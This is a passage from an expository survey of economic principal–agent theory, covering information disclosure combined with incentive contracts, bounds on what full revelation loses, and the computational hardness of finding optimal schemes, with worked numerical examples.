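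In the example, the merged signal gives the agent a rent of 1. If the principal subtracts 1 from both payments, it pays 5.67 after a success and charges 1 after a failure. The agent's expected pay is 0.9 × 5.67 − 0.1 × 1 = 5, which just covers her cost. The principal then earns the whole surplus of 8*d* from states 2 and 3. It earns the same if it reveals the state and subtracts 0.71 in state 2 and 1.25 in state 3.

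Economists often call the general method selling the project to the agent. She pays a fixed fee in advance and keeps the entire reward. After the merged signal, she would expect a reward of 9 from working, less her cost of 5, so the principal can charge her 4.

This works for any number of actions and outcomes. Because the agent keeps the whole reward, she chooses the action with the largest expected surplus at her posterior. The principal sets the fee equal to that surplus, so she is just willing to accept. No contract can earn more, since the principal can never get more than the whole surplus from an agent who is free to refuse. The value function is therefore the largest, over all actions, of the expected surplus

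Σ *q*(ω) [*R*(*a*, ω) − *c*(*a*)],

where *q*(ω) is the posterior probability of state ω. For a fixed action this is linear in the posterior. If the same action has the largest surplus after two signals, it also has the largest surplus after the merged one, and the merged fee is the average of the two old fees. The principal therefore loses nothing by sending one signal per action, even though its contract can depend only on the signal.

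This argument assumes that the agent has enough money to pay the fee and is willing to risk losing it. In state 2 she works, fails 20 percent of the time and loses both her fee and her effort. If she disliked risk, the principal would have to compensate her for it. That compensation would depend on the gap between the two payments, which is again a cost divided by *D*. It would therefore not generally be linear in her belief, and merging could again change the principal's profit.

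### The same example under each kind of contract

The example also shows how much each kind of contract is worth. Castiglioni and Chen give the values for the two signal-dependent schemes. The other values, for the single contract, the state-dependent contract, and the case where the principal can charge the agent, are derived from the same example.

| Contract | Profit beyond 10(1 − 2*d*) | Agent's rent |
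|---|---|---|
| Single (if *d* is below 20/49) | 3*d* | 0, no effort |
| Signal-dependent, direct scheme | 6*d* | 2*d* |
| Signal-dependent, best scheme | (169/28)*d* ≈ 6.036*d* | 1.964*d* |
| State-dependent | (46/7)*d* ≈ 6.571*d* | 1.429*d* |
| No limited liability | 8*d* | 0 |

A single contract that pays for success also pays in state 1, where success is certain and the agent needs no incentive. The cheapest way to get effort in both other states is to pool them and pay 20/3. This raises the profit from those states from 3*d* to 6*d*, but it adds 20/3 × (1 − 2*d*) to the payments in state 1. The gain of 3*d* exceeds the added payments only if *d* is above 20/49, or about 0.41. Bonuses between 6.25 and 20/3 would get effort in state 3 and in some cases of state 2, but they still cost too much in state 1. When *d* is below 20/49, the principal does best to offer no bonus and take whatever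 succeeds by itself.

Under a state-dependent contract, the principal recommends effort in states 2 and 3 without saying which has occurred, and pays only in state 2, where incentives are cheaper. The agent thinks state 2 has probability 1/2, so the bonus must satisfy 1/2 × 0.7 × *b* = 5, which gives *b* = 100/7, or about 14.29. The principal pays 0.8 × 100/7 × *d* = (80/7)*d* in total, which leaves (46/7)*d* of the 18*d* reward. Compared with full revelation, this contract moves all 5 units of incentive from state 3 to state 2 and saves about 0.107 per unit.

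The bonus of 14.29 is larger than the value of a success, so the principal loses money on every success in state 2 and recovers the loss in state 3, where it pays nothing. If bonuses could not exceed 10, the principal would pay 10 in state 2 and 3.75 in state 3 and earn 6.25*d*, which is still more than any signal-dependent contract can earn.

So the principal reveals everything under the best signal-dependent contract, but hides the difference between states 2 and 3 under the best state-dependent one. When a signal merges two states, a signal-dependent contract has to shift incentives towards the state where effort adds more, whether or not they are cheap to provide there, while a state-dependent contract lets the principal choose where to put them.

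Curello and colleagues prove more generally that, in their model, when pay can depend on the state, it is never optimal to reveal the state exactly over any range. The proof pools neighbouring states. Their best effort levels are almost the same, so recommending one level for both loses very little, while the principal still gains by shifting incentives between the states. In an introductory example with a risk-neutral agent and payments capped at 100, hiding everything is better than revealing everything. Hiding saves about 0.82 in payments, because the principal can pay the maximum for success in the best states and nothing in the others. It loses about 0.43, because the agent can no longer adjust her effort to the state.

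### One signal for each pair of action and contract

A weaker version of the revelation principle still holds. If two signals lead to the same action and carry the same contract, the principal can merge them without loss, just as it can under a single contract. The principal therefore never needs more than one signal for each pair of action and contract. The recommendation now includes the contract, as in "make an effort for a bonus of 6.25" rather than "make an effort".

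The ticket buyer in *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* needed a similar fix, but she had only three states to name, whereas a principal who can offer any bonus has infinitely many contracts to choose from. If the company could only offer bonuses of $500, $600 or $1,000, the freelancer would need at most four recommendations: work for $500, work for $600, work for $1,000, or coast for no bonus. In an algorithm for contracts that pay the agent a share of the reward, Castiglioni and Chen limit the shares to a finite list and then use the same merging step.

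*Contracting and Disclosure of Managerial Actions* (Kawamura, 2026) contains a result that fits this version of the principle. A manager privately chooses between two courses of action, such as selling a company or splitting it up, and sends an employee a signal about the choice. The employee's bonus depends on output but cannot depend on the signal, so the contract is the same after every signal. Kawamura proves that any disclosure policy is equivalent to one with two signals, one after which the employee works and one after which he doesn't. Grouping the signals this way doesn't change the manager's choice, because the manager's payoff from each course of action depends only on how often the employee works after it.

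When the contract can vary with the signal, the weaker principle alone does not limit the number of signals. Two signals that recommend the same action can be worth keeping separate if their bonuses differ, and the merging argument does not limit how many different bonuses the principal might want to use.

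## How many signals are needed, and what do simpler schemes lose?

A short argument shows that with signal-dependent contracts, the principal never needs more signals than there are states. Castiglioni and Chen left open how many signals an optimal scheme needs and suspected that the number could be exponential. In *Transparency in Team Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues note only that finitely many are enough.

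### One signal per state

Take any scheme with finitely many signals, each with its own contract. After signal *s* the agent holds a posterior, sees a contract and chooses an action, and the principal earns an expected profit *V*(*s*). Now suppose the principal keeps all of this fixed and changes only how often it sends each signal. Let *w*(*s*) be the overall probability of *s*, and *q*(ω | *s*) the posterior probability of state ω after it. The principal chooses the weights *w*(*s*) to

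maximise the sum of *w*(*s*) *V*(*s*) over all signals, subject to

- the sum of *w*(*s*) *q*(ω | *s*) over all signals being *p*(ω), for every state ω,
- no *w*(*s*) being negative.

The equalities ensure that the posteriors average to the prior, which is all Bayes' rule requires. The agent acts as before, because her choice depends only on her posterior and her contract, and neither has changed.

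This is a linear program with one equality per state. The original weights satisfy its constraints, so the best weights earn at least as much. Such a program always has a best solution with no more non-zero variables than equalities. Suppose there are more signals than states. Because each posterior has one number per state, the principal can raise some weights and lower others without changing the average belief. Profit is linear in the weights, so either this change or its reverse doesn't reduce profit. The principal continues in that direction until some weight reaches zero, drops that signal, and repeats until there are at most as many signals as states.

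For example, suppose the company uses three signals for its two kinds of job:

| Signal | Chance the job is easy | Profit after the signal | Original weight | Without "routine" | Without "easy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Easy" | 1 | $1,350 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| "Routine" | 2/3 | $1,027 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| "Demanding" | 0 | $400 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| *Average profit* | | | *$778* | *$780* | *$776* |

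Moving weight away from "routine" raises profit, so the company drops it and ends up with two signals.

The argument holds even if no best scheme exists. If the principal could always do slightly better, schemes with one signal per state would still get as close to the upper limit as any others.

The limit can't be lowered in general. Castiglioni and Chen's counterexample has three states and needs three signals, and it can be extended to need any number. Suppose each state has a number *x* between 0 and 1, and the job succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.1*x* without effort and 0.8 + 0.2*x* with it. States 2 and 3 of the counterexample are the cases *x* = 0 and *x* = 1. The principal always wants effort, and its profit is the strictly convex function 2*x* − 2 + 30/(7 + *x*) found earlier, so pooling states with different values of *x* lowers its profit. With a hundred such states, the best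 scheme needs a hundred signals, although the agent has only two actions.

In Castiglioni and Chen's model, a problem's description lists the outcome probabilities for every state, so the number of signals can't be exponential in the size of the description. The number of signals can still be enormous if a few facts generate many states, as with the recruiter's 20 applicants and 3.5 billion states.

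For contracts that pay the agent a share of the reward, Castiglioni and Chen give a limit on the number of signals that doesn't depend on the number of states. The principal rounds each share up to the next multiple of a small number ε. A higher share never leads the agent to an action with a lower expected reward, so if the reward is at most 1, the principal loses at most ε. Merging signals with the same share and action then leaves roughly *n*/ε signals, one for each combination of the *n* actions and 1/ε shares. In the company's case, a bonus for success is such a share. Rounding every bonus up to a multiple of $20 costs at most $20 per job, and the company then needs at most 100 signals that lead to work, however many kinds of job there are.

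None of this tells the principal which posteriors to choose, and finding them is the hard part of the computation.

### What direct schemes lose

The loss from using a direct scheme in Castiglioni and Chen's counterexample is *d*/28 out of a total of 10(1 − 2*d*) + (169/28)*d*. As a share of that total, the loss approaches its maximum of 1/169, or about 0.6 percent, as *d* approaches 1/2. The company with easy and hard jobs loses about 1.1 percent, earning $771 instead of $780.

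Castiglioni and Chen give no worst-case ratio for direct schemes, and the small losses in these examples are not typical of what can happen. Suppose a repair is worth $10,000 and working carefully costs the freelancer $100. Nearly all jobs are almost hopeless, but a few are easy:

| | Hard job | Easy job |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Chance of success if she works | 0.012 | 1 |
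| Chance of success if she coasts | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bonus needed if she knows the difficulty | $8,333 | $250 |
| Company's profit with that bonus | $20 | $9,750 |

Under full revelation the company earns an average of 0.995 × $20 + 0.005 × $9,750 = $68.65 per job. As before, the best direct scheme either always or never recommends work at each difficulty.

| Scheme | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Full revelation | $68.65 |
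| Work on hard jobs only | $49.90 |
| Work on easy jobs only | $48.75 |
| Work on every job | $47.88 |

The best direct scheme loses 27 percent. If the company recommends work on every job, the bonus has to be about $7,174, mainly because of the hard jobs, and the freelancer would collect it on 60 percent of the easy jobs without trying. If the company recommends work at only one difficulty, it gives up the profit from effort at the other. In similar examples with different numbers, the loss gets close to one third.

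### What full revelation loses

Castiglioni and Chen also asked how well full revelation does compared with the best signal-dependent scheme. They noted that an earlier result on linear contracts implies a bound that grows in proportion to the number of actions, and left open whether a constant bound is possible. Dütting and colleagues answer this by finding how large the ratio of the best scheme's profit to the profit under full revelation can get.

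| Setting | Largest possible ratio | Full revelation earns at least |
|---|---|---|
| One agent who works or doesn't | 9/8 | 89 percent of the best profit |
| One agent with *n* actions | grows in proportion to *n* | no fixed percentage |
| Team whose members are substitutes | 4/3 | 75 percent of the best profit |
| Team whose members are complements | unlimited | nothing guaranteed |

Their proofs of the 9/8 and 4/3 bounds rely on what they call the All-or-Nothing Lemma, which reduces the problem to comparing full revelation with saying nothing. Suppose that, for every prior, full revelation earns the principal at least 8/9 of what saying nothing would. After any signal in the best scheme, the agent learns nothing more, so the principal earns what it would by saying nothing to an agent who started with the belief she now holds. By assumption, telling her the state at that point would earn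 at least 8/9 as much. Telling her the state after every signal is equivalent to telling her at the start, so full revelation earns at least 8/9 of what the best scheme earns.

For one agent who either works or doesn't, the worst case has two states. In one, the job always succeeds with effort and always fails without it. In the other, effort helps so little that the principal doesn't mind whether the agent works. Suppose again that a repair is worth $10,000 and effort costs $100. Two percent of jobs are in the first state, and the rest succeed 4 percent of the time with effort and 2 percent without.

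If the company reveals the kind of job, it pays $100 for success on the first kind and earns $9,900. On the second kind it would have to offer $5,000 and would earn 0.04 × $5,000 = $200, the same as if she coasts. Its average profit is $394. If the company says nothing, effort raises the chance of success by 3.96 percentage points on average, so a bonus of $2,525 is enough. The company then earns about $443, or 12 percent more. As the cost of effort shrinks relative to the value of a repair, with the other numbers adjusted to match, the gain approaches 12.5 percent. This is the opposite of the previous example, because the jobs where effort adds most have no rent, so merging the two kinds lowers the average rent.

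Dütting and colleagues also prove that full revelation is optimal for this kind of agent when the project can never succeed without effort and she therefore gets no rent.

With more actions, full revelation can do much worse, because knowing the state can help the agent shirk. In one example, every action except the most demanding one has two versions, and only one version works in each state. An agent who knows the state can pick the version that works, while one who doesn't succeeds with an easier action only half the time, so the principal can induce the most demanding action for much less. With 19 actions, the principal earns 1 under full revelation and 5 by revealing nothing, and the ratio keeps growing with the number of actions. So the constant bound that Castiglioni and Chen asked about exists for two actions but not in general.

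### Teams

Dütting and colleagues mainly study teams. Each member privately chooses whether to work, and the principal sees only whether the project succeeds. The principal pays each member a share of the reward. As with the freelancer's bonus, the share that makes someone work is their cost of working divided by what their work adds to the expected reward. Members are substitutes if each adds less when more of the others work, like several people checking the same code for a bug.

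Suppose the principal reveals nothing about the state and hires its best team. Working costs one member 1 percent of the project's value and raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points on average, so his share is 10 percent. If the principal instead reveals the state, and the member adds only 5 points in that state, he needs a 20 percent share to work. The principal could pay it, or dismiss him and lose the 5 points.

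If the principal tosses a coin to decide whether to keep a member who adds half his usual contribution, his average share is still 10 percent, and the average loss is 2.5 points, a quarter of his usual contribution. In general, a member who adds a fraction *t* of his usual contribution *d* needs 1/*t* times his usual share. The principal keeps him with probability *t*, so the average payment is unchanged. It dismisses him with probability 1 − *t*, which loses *t*(1 − *t*)*d* on average, never more than *d*/4. The principal keeps members who add more than usual, because they need a smaller share than usual.

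With substitutes, dismissing one member makes the others' work more valuable, so they need smaller shares. The members' individual contributions also add up to no more than the whole team's chance of success. The principal therefore loses at most a quarter of its profit by revealing the state. Dütting and colleagues replace the random choice with a fixed rule. It considers members one at a time, starting with those who add most relative to their average, and keeps or dismisses each one depending on which gives the higher running estimate of the final profit. This does at least as well as choosing at random. They first proved a bound with a weaker constant by hand, then tightened it to 4/3 with help from language models, and published proofs that a computer can check.

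An example with ten people shows how the loss arises. In each state a different person is the star, who adds 53 points while each of the others adds 5. If the principal says nothing, everyone adds 10 points on average, and it can hire all ten for a quarter of the reward in total, keeping about 75 percent of the project's value. If it reveals the star, the other nine become more expensive, and it hires the star and only five others. It pays out about the same total share, but the project succeeds 79 percent of the time, so it keeps about 60 percent of the value. The profit from saying nothing is therefore 1.25 times the profit from revealing the star, and this ratio rises towards 4/3 with more people.

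The argument fails when members are complements, meaning that each adds more when others work, because dismissing one member can ruin the project. In Dütting and colleagues' example, two people, A and B, have costs of 2 and 4, and the two states are equally likely. The table gives the expected reward.

| Who works | State 0 | State 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 2 | 20/21 |
| Only B | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 8 | 20/3 |

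If the principal reveals state 0, A needs 1/3 of the reward and B needs 2/3. If it reveals state 1, they need 3/10 and 7/10. The shares add up to the whole reward in both states, and hiring only one person isn't profitable either, so the principal earns nothing. If the principal reveals nothing, A needs 6/19 and B needs 28/41, about 99.9 percent of the reward in total. Each person's share is then their cost divided by their average contribution, and that share is lower than the average of the two shares they would need if they knew the state.

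The ratio is infinite only because full revelation earns exactly zero. By saying nothing, the principal gains 0.009 out of an expected reward of 7.33. The example rules out any guarantee for complements, but it doesn't show that the amounts involved are large.

For substitutes, the keep-or-dismiss argument also gives an algorithm in which the principal announces the state and then searches for a good team in that state.

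1. It tries every small group of people who need large shares, since only a few of them can belong to a profitable team.
2. It adds others in order of how much they contribute per square root of their cost, up to a limit.
3. It dismisses some of them by a version of the keep-or-dismiss rule, refills the team to the same limit, and repeats until the reward is high enough.
4. It returns the most profitable team it has found.

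To leave enough money for the people with large shares, the search also tries inflating everyone else's costs when it picks them, then pays them according to their true costs. In a known state, the resulting contract earns at least the best profit divided by 2.311. The previous best factor for algorithms of this kind was 6.128. Full revelation can lose another factor of 4/3, so the combined factor is 3.081, which guarantees about 32 percent of the best profit. Most of the loss comes from the difficulty of finding a good team. For any fixed accuracy, the running time is polynomial in the number of people.

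### When pay can depend on the state

The ratios above all compare full revelation with the best signal-dependent scheme. A principal whose payments can also depend on the state can earn more, so full revelation loses more against that benchmark.

In the example with the 9/8 ratio, the company could pay $5,000 for success on the 2 percent of jobs where effort always succeeds, and nothing on the rest. A freelancer who doesn't know which kind of job she has expects to gain 0.02 × $5,000 = $100 from working, which covers her cost. The company then earns $492, compared with $443 from revealing nothing under a signal-dependent contract and $394 under full revelation.

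With one agent who either works or doesn't, full revelation still earns the principal at least half of what any contract could. In a state where effort is worth its cost, the agent's rent is at most what the principal would earn if the agent didn't work. The principal can always get that amount without paying the agent, so its profit is at least as large as the rent, and therefore at least half of the surplus. Some examples with one agent and two actions come arbitrarily close to one half.

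Economists have mostly asked whether full revelation is exactly optimal. Curello and colleagues find that, in their model, it can be optimal only if pay cannot depend on the state. If pay can depend on the state and the agent is risk neutral, the principal can do better than full revelation by dividing the states into some finite number of equal intervals and revealing only which interval contains the state.

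Kwak, whose contracts cannot depend on the state, considers a principal who wants the highest effort in every state. According to Dütting and colleagues, Kwak found that the answer depends on how states rank by the increase in the chance of success from effort and by the rate of that increase. This seems to match the earlier rule for keeping two signals separate, which compares how states rank by *D*, the gain from effort, and by *f*/*D*, where *f* is the chance of success without effort. If the rate of increase means *D*/*f*, separate signals are better when the states rank in opposite orders by *D* and *D*/*f*.

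Curello and colleagues describe work by Jung, Kim and Lee (2022) in which the state is the agent's attitude to risk, which doesn't affect how productive her effort is. Revealing the state therefore doesn't help the agent match her effort to the job, and less information is always better for the principal.

Jehiel proved that full transparency is suboptimal in a wide range of settings, but not by how much. Dütting and colleagues wanted to explain why organisations still use it so widely, and why some laws require employers to share business information with their staff. Their 4/3 bound partly explains this. If the members of a team are substitutes and pay cannot depend on the state, a principal that tells them everything loses at most a quarter of the maximum profit.

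## Can an optimal scheme be computed?

The principal never needs more signals than there are states, but still has to find the right posteriors and payments. Castiglioni and Chen show that a computer can get arbitrarily close to the best scheme in reasonable time if the contract is state-dependent or pays the agent a fixed share of the reward. They also show that this is almost certainly impossible for signal-dependent and single contracts in general.

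### Two unknowns multiplied together

If the principal fixes either its signals or its payments, choosing the other is a linear program. For fixed signals, the standard method, given in the survey by Dütting and colleagues, is to solve a linear program for each action to find the cheapest contract that gets the agent to take it, then choose the most profitable of these contracts. With ten actions, that takes ten linear programs per signal. If the principal chooses both signals and payments, the program is bilinear because it multiplies one unknown by another.

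If the principal improves signals and payments in turn, it can get stuck at a scheme that isn't optimal. Suppose the company starts by telling the freelancer nothing, so the best bonus is about $714. If it keeps that bonus for every description of the job, changing the descriptions can't help, because she already works on every job. The procedure stops at a profit of $771, although full revelation with separate bonuses earns $780.

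A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as filling in a very large sudoku. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, an assumption written as P ≠ NP. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption, is false. This does not affect the results below, which assume only P ≠ NP.

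When the exact optimum is too hard to compute, the next best option is an approximation scheme, which gets within any chosen error ε of the optimum. Feldman (2025) gives the usual definitions in *Combinatorial Contract Design*. A polynomial-time approximation scheme runs in polynomial time for each fixed ε, but its running time may grow very quickly as ε shrinks. A *fully* polynomial-time scheme also runs in time polynomial in 1/ε. Feldman measures the error as a proportion of the optimum. Castiglioni and Chen mostly measure it in absolute terms, after scaling rewards and costs to lie between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.01 is one percent of the largest possible reward.

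### State-dependent contracts

With a state-dependent contract, the principal can remove the product by treating it as a single unknown, much as Dughmi and colleagues did when the principal could see the action. Direct schemes are enough, so there is one signal for each action *a*. Let

*y*(*a*, ω, *j*) = π(*a* | ω) × *z*(*a*, ω, *j*),

which is the chance of recommending *a* in state ω multiplied by the payment for outcome *j*. The expected payment if the agent then takes action *b* is a weighted sum of these numbers:

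*Y*(*a*, *b*, ω) = the sum over outcomes *j* of *F*(*j* | *b*, ω) × *y*(*a*, ω, *j*).

The principal chooses the π and *y* to maximise the sum over all states and actions of

*p*(ω) [π(*a* | ω) *R*(*a*, ω) − *Y*(*a*, *a*, ω)],

subject to

- Σ *p*(ω) [*Y*(*a*, *a*, ω) − π(*a* | ω) *c*(*a*)] ≥ Σ *p*(ω) [*Y*(*a*, *b*, ω) − π(*a* | ω) *c*(*b*)] for every *a* and *b*,
- the π(*a* | ω) for each state adding up to 1,
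- no π or *y* being negative.

The objective and the constraints are now linear. With ten actions, a hundred states and five outcomes, the program has 6,000 unknowns, and a computer can solve it easily. To recover the payments, the principal divides each *y* by its π.

The division fails if a solution to the program has some *y* above zero where π is zero. This *y* represents a payment in a state where the principal never sends the signal. In the program, the payment costs the principal money and motivates the agent, but no real contract can include it. Castiglioni and Chen call such solutions irregular.

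### Why there may be no best scheme

Irregular solutions arise because, in some problems, the principal can improve slightly on any scheme. Castiglioni and Chen show this with an example that has three equally likely states and three actions.

| Reward to the principal | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1/2, half the time | 0 | 1, half the time | 0 |
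| Action 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 |

The principal would like action 2 in state 2 and action 3 in the other two states. That would create an average surplus of (3/8 + 1 + 7/8)/3 = 3/4, so the principal can't earn more than 3/4. But if it pays the agent for the rewards in states 1 and 3, she can take action 1 and collect half the payments at no cost. To stop her, the principal has to pay twice what action 3 costs her, which leaves it with only 2/3.

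The principal can get around this by recommending action 3 in states 1 and 3 and, very occasionally, in state 2. In state 2, action 3 leads to a worthless outcome, X, that neither of the other actions produces in that state. The principal pays a very large amount for outcome X in state 2 and nothing otherwise. When action 3 is recommended, the agent can't tell which state she is in, and only action 3 gives her a chance at the payment. The principal can set the payment so that its expected value just covers her expected cost, which leaves her no rent.

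| Chance of recommending action 3 in state 2 | Payment for outcome X | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.46 | 0.7388 |
| 0.3% | 83.5 | 0.7489 |
| 0.03% | 833.5 | 0.7499 |

Each time the principal recommends action 3 in state 2, it loses the reward of 1 it would have got from action 2, so it wants to do this as rarely as possible. But if it never does, the payment is never made and the agent goes back to action 1. The profit can therefore approach 3/4 but not reach it. The linear program reaches 3/4 by setting the probability of this recommendation to zero and the product *y* to 1/4.

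### Repairing the solution

Castiglioni and Chen turn an irregular solution into a real scheme in three steps.

1. **Reserve.** The principal lowers the probability of every signal by a small fraction ε and sets this probability aside.
2. **Redistribute.** Wherever the program pays with probability zero, the principal gives that signal a sliver of what it set aside. Every payment now has a positive probability to divide by.
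3. **Share the profit.** These changes can make disobeying slightly better for the agent, by at most a small amount ξ. To make up for this, the principal adds to every payment a small share η of whatever it would have kept.

The last step limits the principal's loss if the agent doesn't follow the original recommendation, though it doesn't guarantee that she will. Before this step, she could gain at most ξ by disobeying, and now she also receives a share η of the principal's profit. If she switches to an action that lowers this profit by more than ξ/η, she loses more than she gains. The principal therefore loses at most ξ/η per signal from her switching, plus the share η that it gave away. Setting η = √ξ makes these two amounts equal, and with *n* actions the total loss is at most (*n* + 1)√ξ. With three actions, an error of 0.01 requires a ξ of about 0.0000016.

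The procedure takes time polynomial in the size of the problem and in the logarithm of 1/ζ, where ζ is the allowed error, so each extra decimal place of accuracy adds only modestly to the time. In *Transparency in Team Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues describe this as essentially the best possible result, since no algorithm can find an optimum when none exists.

A limit on payments removes the difficulty. If no payment may exceed *B*, the principal adds the constraint *y*(*a*, ω, *j*) ≤ *B* × π(*a* | ω), which is linear and forces *y* to be zero wherever π is zero. Merging signals never breaks this limit, so direct schemes are still enough, and solving the program gives an exact optimum.

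### Signal-dependent contracts

If the payment depends only on the signal, the ratio of *y* to π must be the same in every state. That condition isn't linear, so the substitution doesn't make the problem linear. Castiglioni and Chen prove that finding a scheme within about 0.021 of the best is NP-hard.

Their proof starts with a result about graphs by Khot and Saket (2012). A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them, like a group of wedding guests who are all on speaking terms. Khot and Saket showed that it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of graph:

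- graphs in which three separate independent sets each contain 33 percent of the vertices,
- graphs in which no independent set contains even a ninth of the vertices.

Castiglioni and Chen turn any graph with *N* vertices into a contract problem. The vertices become equally likely states, and each vertex also has its own outcome, which is worth nothing to the principal. One further outcome, success, is worth 1. Let δ be the probability 1/(100,000 × *N*). The agent can choose from the following actions, with one action of each of the last three kinds for every vertex *v*.

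| Action | Cost | Chance of success | Chance of an outcome named after a vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1/4 | 1/2 | δ, for the vertex of the true state |
| Bet on *v* | 1/16 | 1/4 | δ × *N*/9 for *v*, if *v* is the true state |
| Claim *v* | 0 | 0 | δ/10 for *v*, in every state |
| Exploit *v* | 0 | 0 | 1 for *v*, if the true state is a neighbour of *v* |

Suppose the principal pays only for success. It must pay 3/4 to make the agent prefer working to betting, which leaves the principal an expected profit of 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The principal earns more by getting the agent to bet, which requires a payment of only 1/4 and gives an expected profit of 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, or 0.1875.

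To earn more, the principal has to pay for the named outcomes. Suppose a signal tells the agent that the true state is one of *k* equally likely vertices, and the contract pays *P* for any outcome named after one of them. If she works, she collects *P* with probability δ, whichever vertex is the true one. If she bets on *v*, her chance of collecting is *N*/9 times as large, but only when *v* is the true state, which has probability 1/*k*. Working costs her 3/16 more than betting, so she works if

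δ*P* × (1 − *N*/(9*k*)) ≥ 3/16.

The larger the set of vertices, the less the principal has to pay. If the set contains 33 percent of all vertices, the expected payment δ*P* is about 0.283, and the principal keeps 0.217 of the expected reward of 0.5 from work. If the set contains a sixth of the vertices, the expected payment is 0.5625, which is more than that reward.

The set also has to be independent. *P* has to be very large, about 28,000 × *N*, because the agent collects it so rarely. If the set contained two neighbouring vertices *u* and *v*, the agent could choose "exploit *v*" at no cost and collect *P* for certain whenever *u* was the true state, so she would never work. The "claim" actions rule out another strategy, in which the principal attaches an extremely large payment to a vertex that is almost certainly not the true state.

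So the principal can make working profitable only by finding large independent sets. If three of them cover all but 1 percent of the vertices, the principal can send one signal for each set and a fourth, with no payments, for the remaining vertices. This earns at least 13563/63040, or about 0.2151. If no independent set contains a ninth of the vertices, no scheme earns as much as 31/160, or about 0.1938. An algorithm that always came within 0.021 of the best profit, or always earned at least 91 percent of it, could therefore distinguish the two kinds of graph, which is NP-hard.

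The hard part is deciding how to divide the states among the signals. The number of signals adds little difficulty, since four are enough for a profit of 0.2151. Three of the four lead to the same action, "work", but carry different payments. The principal can't merge these three, because the combined set would contain neighbouring states and the agent would exploit one of them.

### Limiting the payments

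For a graph with 100 vertices, the payments in the proof are nearly three million times the value of a success. Castiglioni and Chen show that the hardness depends on such large payments. If no payment may exceed a constant *B*, they can approximate the best scheme to any accuracy in quasi-polynomial time, which grows roughly like *n* raised to the power log *n*. For *n* = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps, which is far too many in practice but far fewer than the 10³⁰¹ steps of an exponential method.

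Their algorithm replaces each posterior with simpler ones. If the principal draws *K* states at random from a posterior, the frequencies in the sample form a rough copy of it. With bounded payments, the copy gives nearly the right expected payment for every action. For this to hold for all *n* actions at once, *K* needs to grow only with the logarithm of *n*. The copies average to the original posterior, so the principal can replace the original signal with one signal for each copy.

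The algorithm therefore lists every posterior that a sample of *K* states can produce, computes the best contract for each, and uses a linear program to decide how often to send each signal. Because these posteriors only approximate the original ones, obedience may fail by a small amount, and the principal again fixes this by sharing a little of its profit. The method fails without a limit on payments, because an action may pay a very large amount in a single state, as "exploit" does, and a small sample can easily miss that state.

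Castiglioni and Chen give no hardness result for bounded payments, so a polynomial-time scheme may still exist.

A limit on payments also matters for whether a best scheme exists. The three-state example above needs a contract that depends on the state, because action 2 also leads to outcome X in states 1 and 3, and a payment for X in every state would reward action 2. But suppose action 2 led to some other worthless outcome in those states. X would then occur only after action 3 in state 2, so the principal could promise the fortune for X whatever the state. Profits would be the same as in the table and would again approach 3/4 without reaching it, so there may be no best scheme with signal-dependent contracts either.

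### A single contract

With a single contract, direct schemes are enough and a best scheme always exists, but Castiglioni and Chen prove that it is NP-hard even to approximate one.

This proof uses dominating sets. Given *N* districts, each bordering at most three others, a dominating set is a choice of districts such that every district is either chosen or borders a chosen one. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, even approximately.

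In the contract problem, each district has an outcome worth 1 to the principal, and there are two equally likely kinds of state for each district.

- **A work state.** The agent can spend 1/2 to produce the outcome of this district or of one of its neighbours, or she can do nothing.
- **A free state.** She can produce this district's outcome at no cost.

The actions that work in one state achieve nothing in any other, so an agent who didn't know the state would have to guess which action to take. Castiglioni and Chen prove that the best scheme reveals the state.

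The principal now has to choose one list of payments for all states. In a work state, the agent works only if some outcome within reach pays her at least 1/2. So to get work in every such state, the principal has to offer 1/2 for every outcome in some dominating set *S*. It also pays these bonuses in the free states, where the agent would have produced the outcome anyway. Its profit is 1/4 from the work states and 1/2 − |*S*|/(4*N*) from the free states, where |*S*| is the number of districts in *S*. Each district in *S* costs it 1/(4*N*), so it wants the smallest dominating set.

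With six districts in a ring, for example, two opposite districts border all the others. The principal earns 3/4 − 2/24 = 0.667 by offering bonuses for those two outcomes, but only 0.5 by offering them for all six. On a large, irregular map, the principal has to pick the right subset of outcomes from an enormous number of possibilities, and nobody knows a fast way to do this. Geffner's promises involve the same kind of choice, and they are NP-hard to optimise when the principal has to fix them in advance.

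In this proof, the principal already knows that the best signalling scheme is to reveal everything. Full revelation is also a direct scheme here, because each state calls for a different action. The whole difficulty therefore lies in the payments, and knowing that one recommendation per action is enough does not reduce it.

The problem resembles offering one contract to workers whose types are unknown, with the state in place of the worker's type. Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2021) had already proved that problem hard, and Castiglioni and Chen take the two numbers in their result from that work. It is NP-hard to tell whether the best profit is at least 0.67820 or at most 0.67802. This rules out approximation schemes, but the two numbers differ by only about 0.03 percent, so an algorithm that guarantees 99 percent of the best profit would not contradict the result. The hardness result for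 signal-dependent contracts is much stronger in this respect.

*Single-dimensional Contract Design* (2025) gives a related hardness result for the case where the state is known and workers differ only in a single factor that multiplies their cost of effort. Unless P = NP, this case has no fully polynomial-time approximation scheme with absolute error.

### Paying a share of the reward

Both hardness proofs need many outcomes and a contract that can set a separate payment for each. A linear contract can't do this, because it pays the agent a fixed share α of the principal's reward. Castiglioni and Chen's example is a lost-wallet notice that promises the finder half the cash inside.

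For a single share, their algorithm tries every value on a grid.

1. It lists the shares 0, ε, 2ε and so on up to 1.
2. For each share, it solves the persuasion program to find the best signals.
3. It keeps the most profitable combination.

A repair is worth $2,000 to the company, so each increase of 5 percentage points in the share adds $100 to the bonus. Here are some of the 21 shares on that grid, along with the true optimum.

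| Share | Bonus | The company recommends work on | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | no jobs | $360 |
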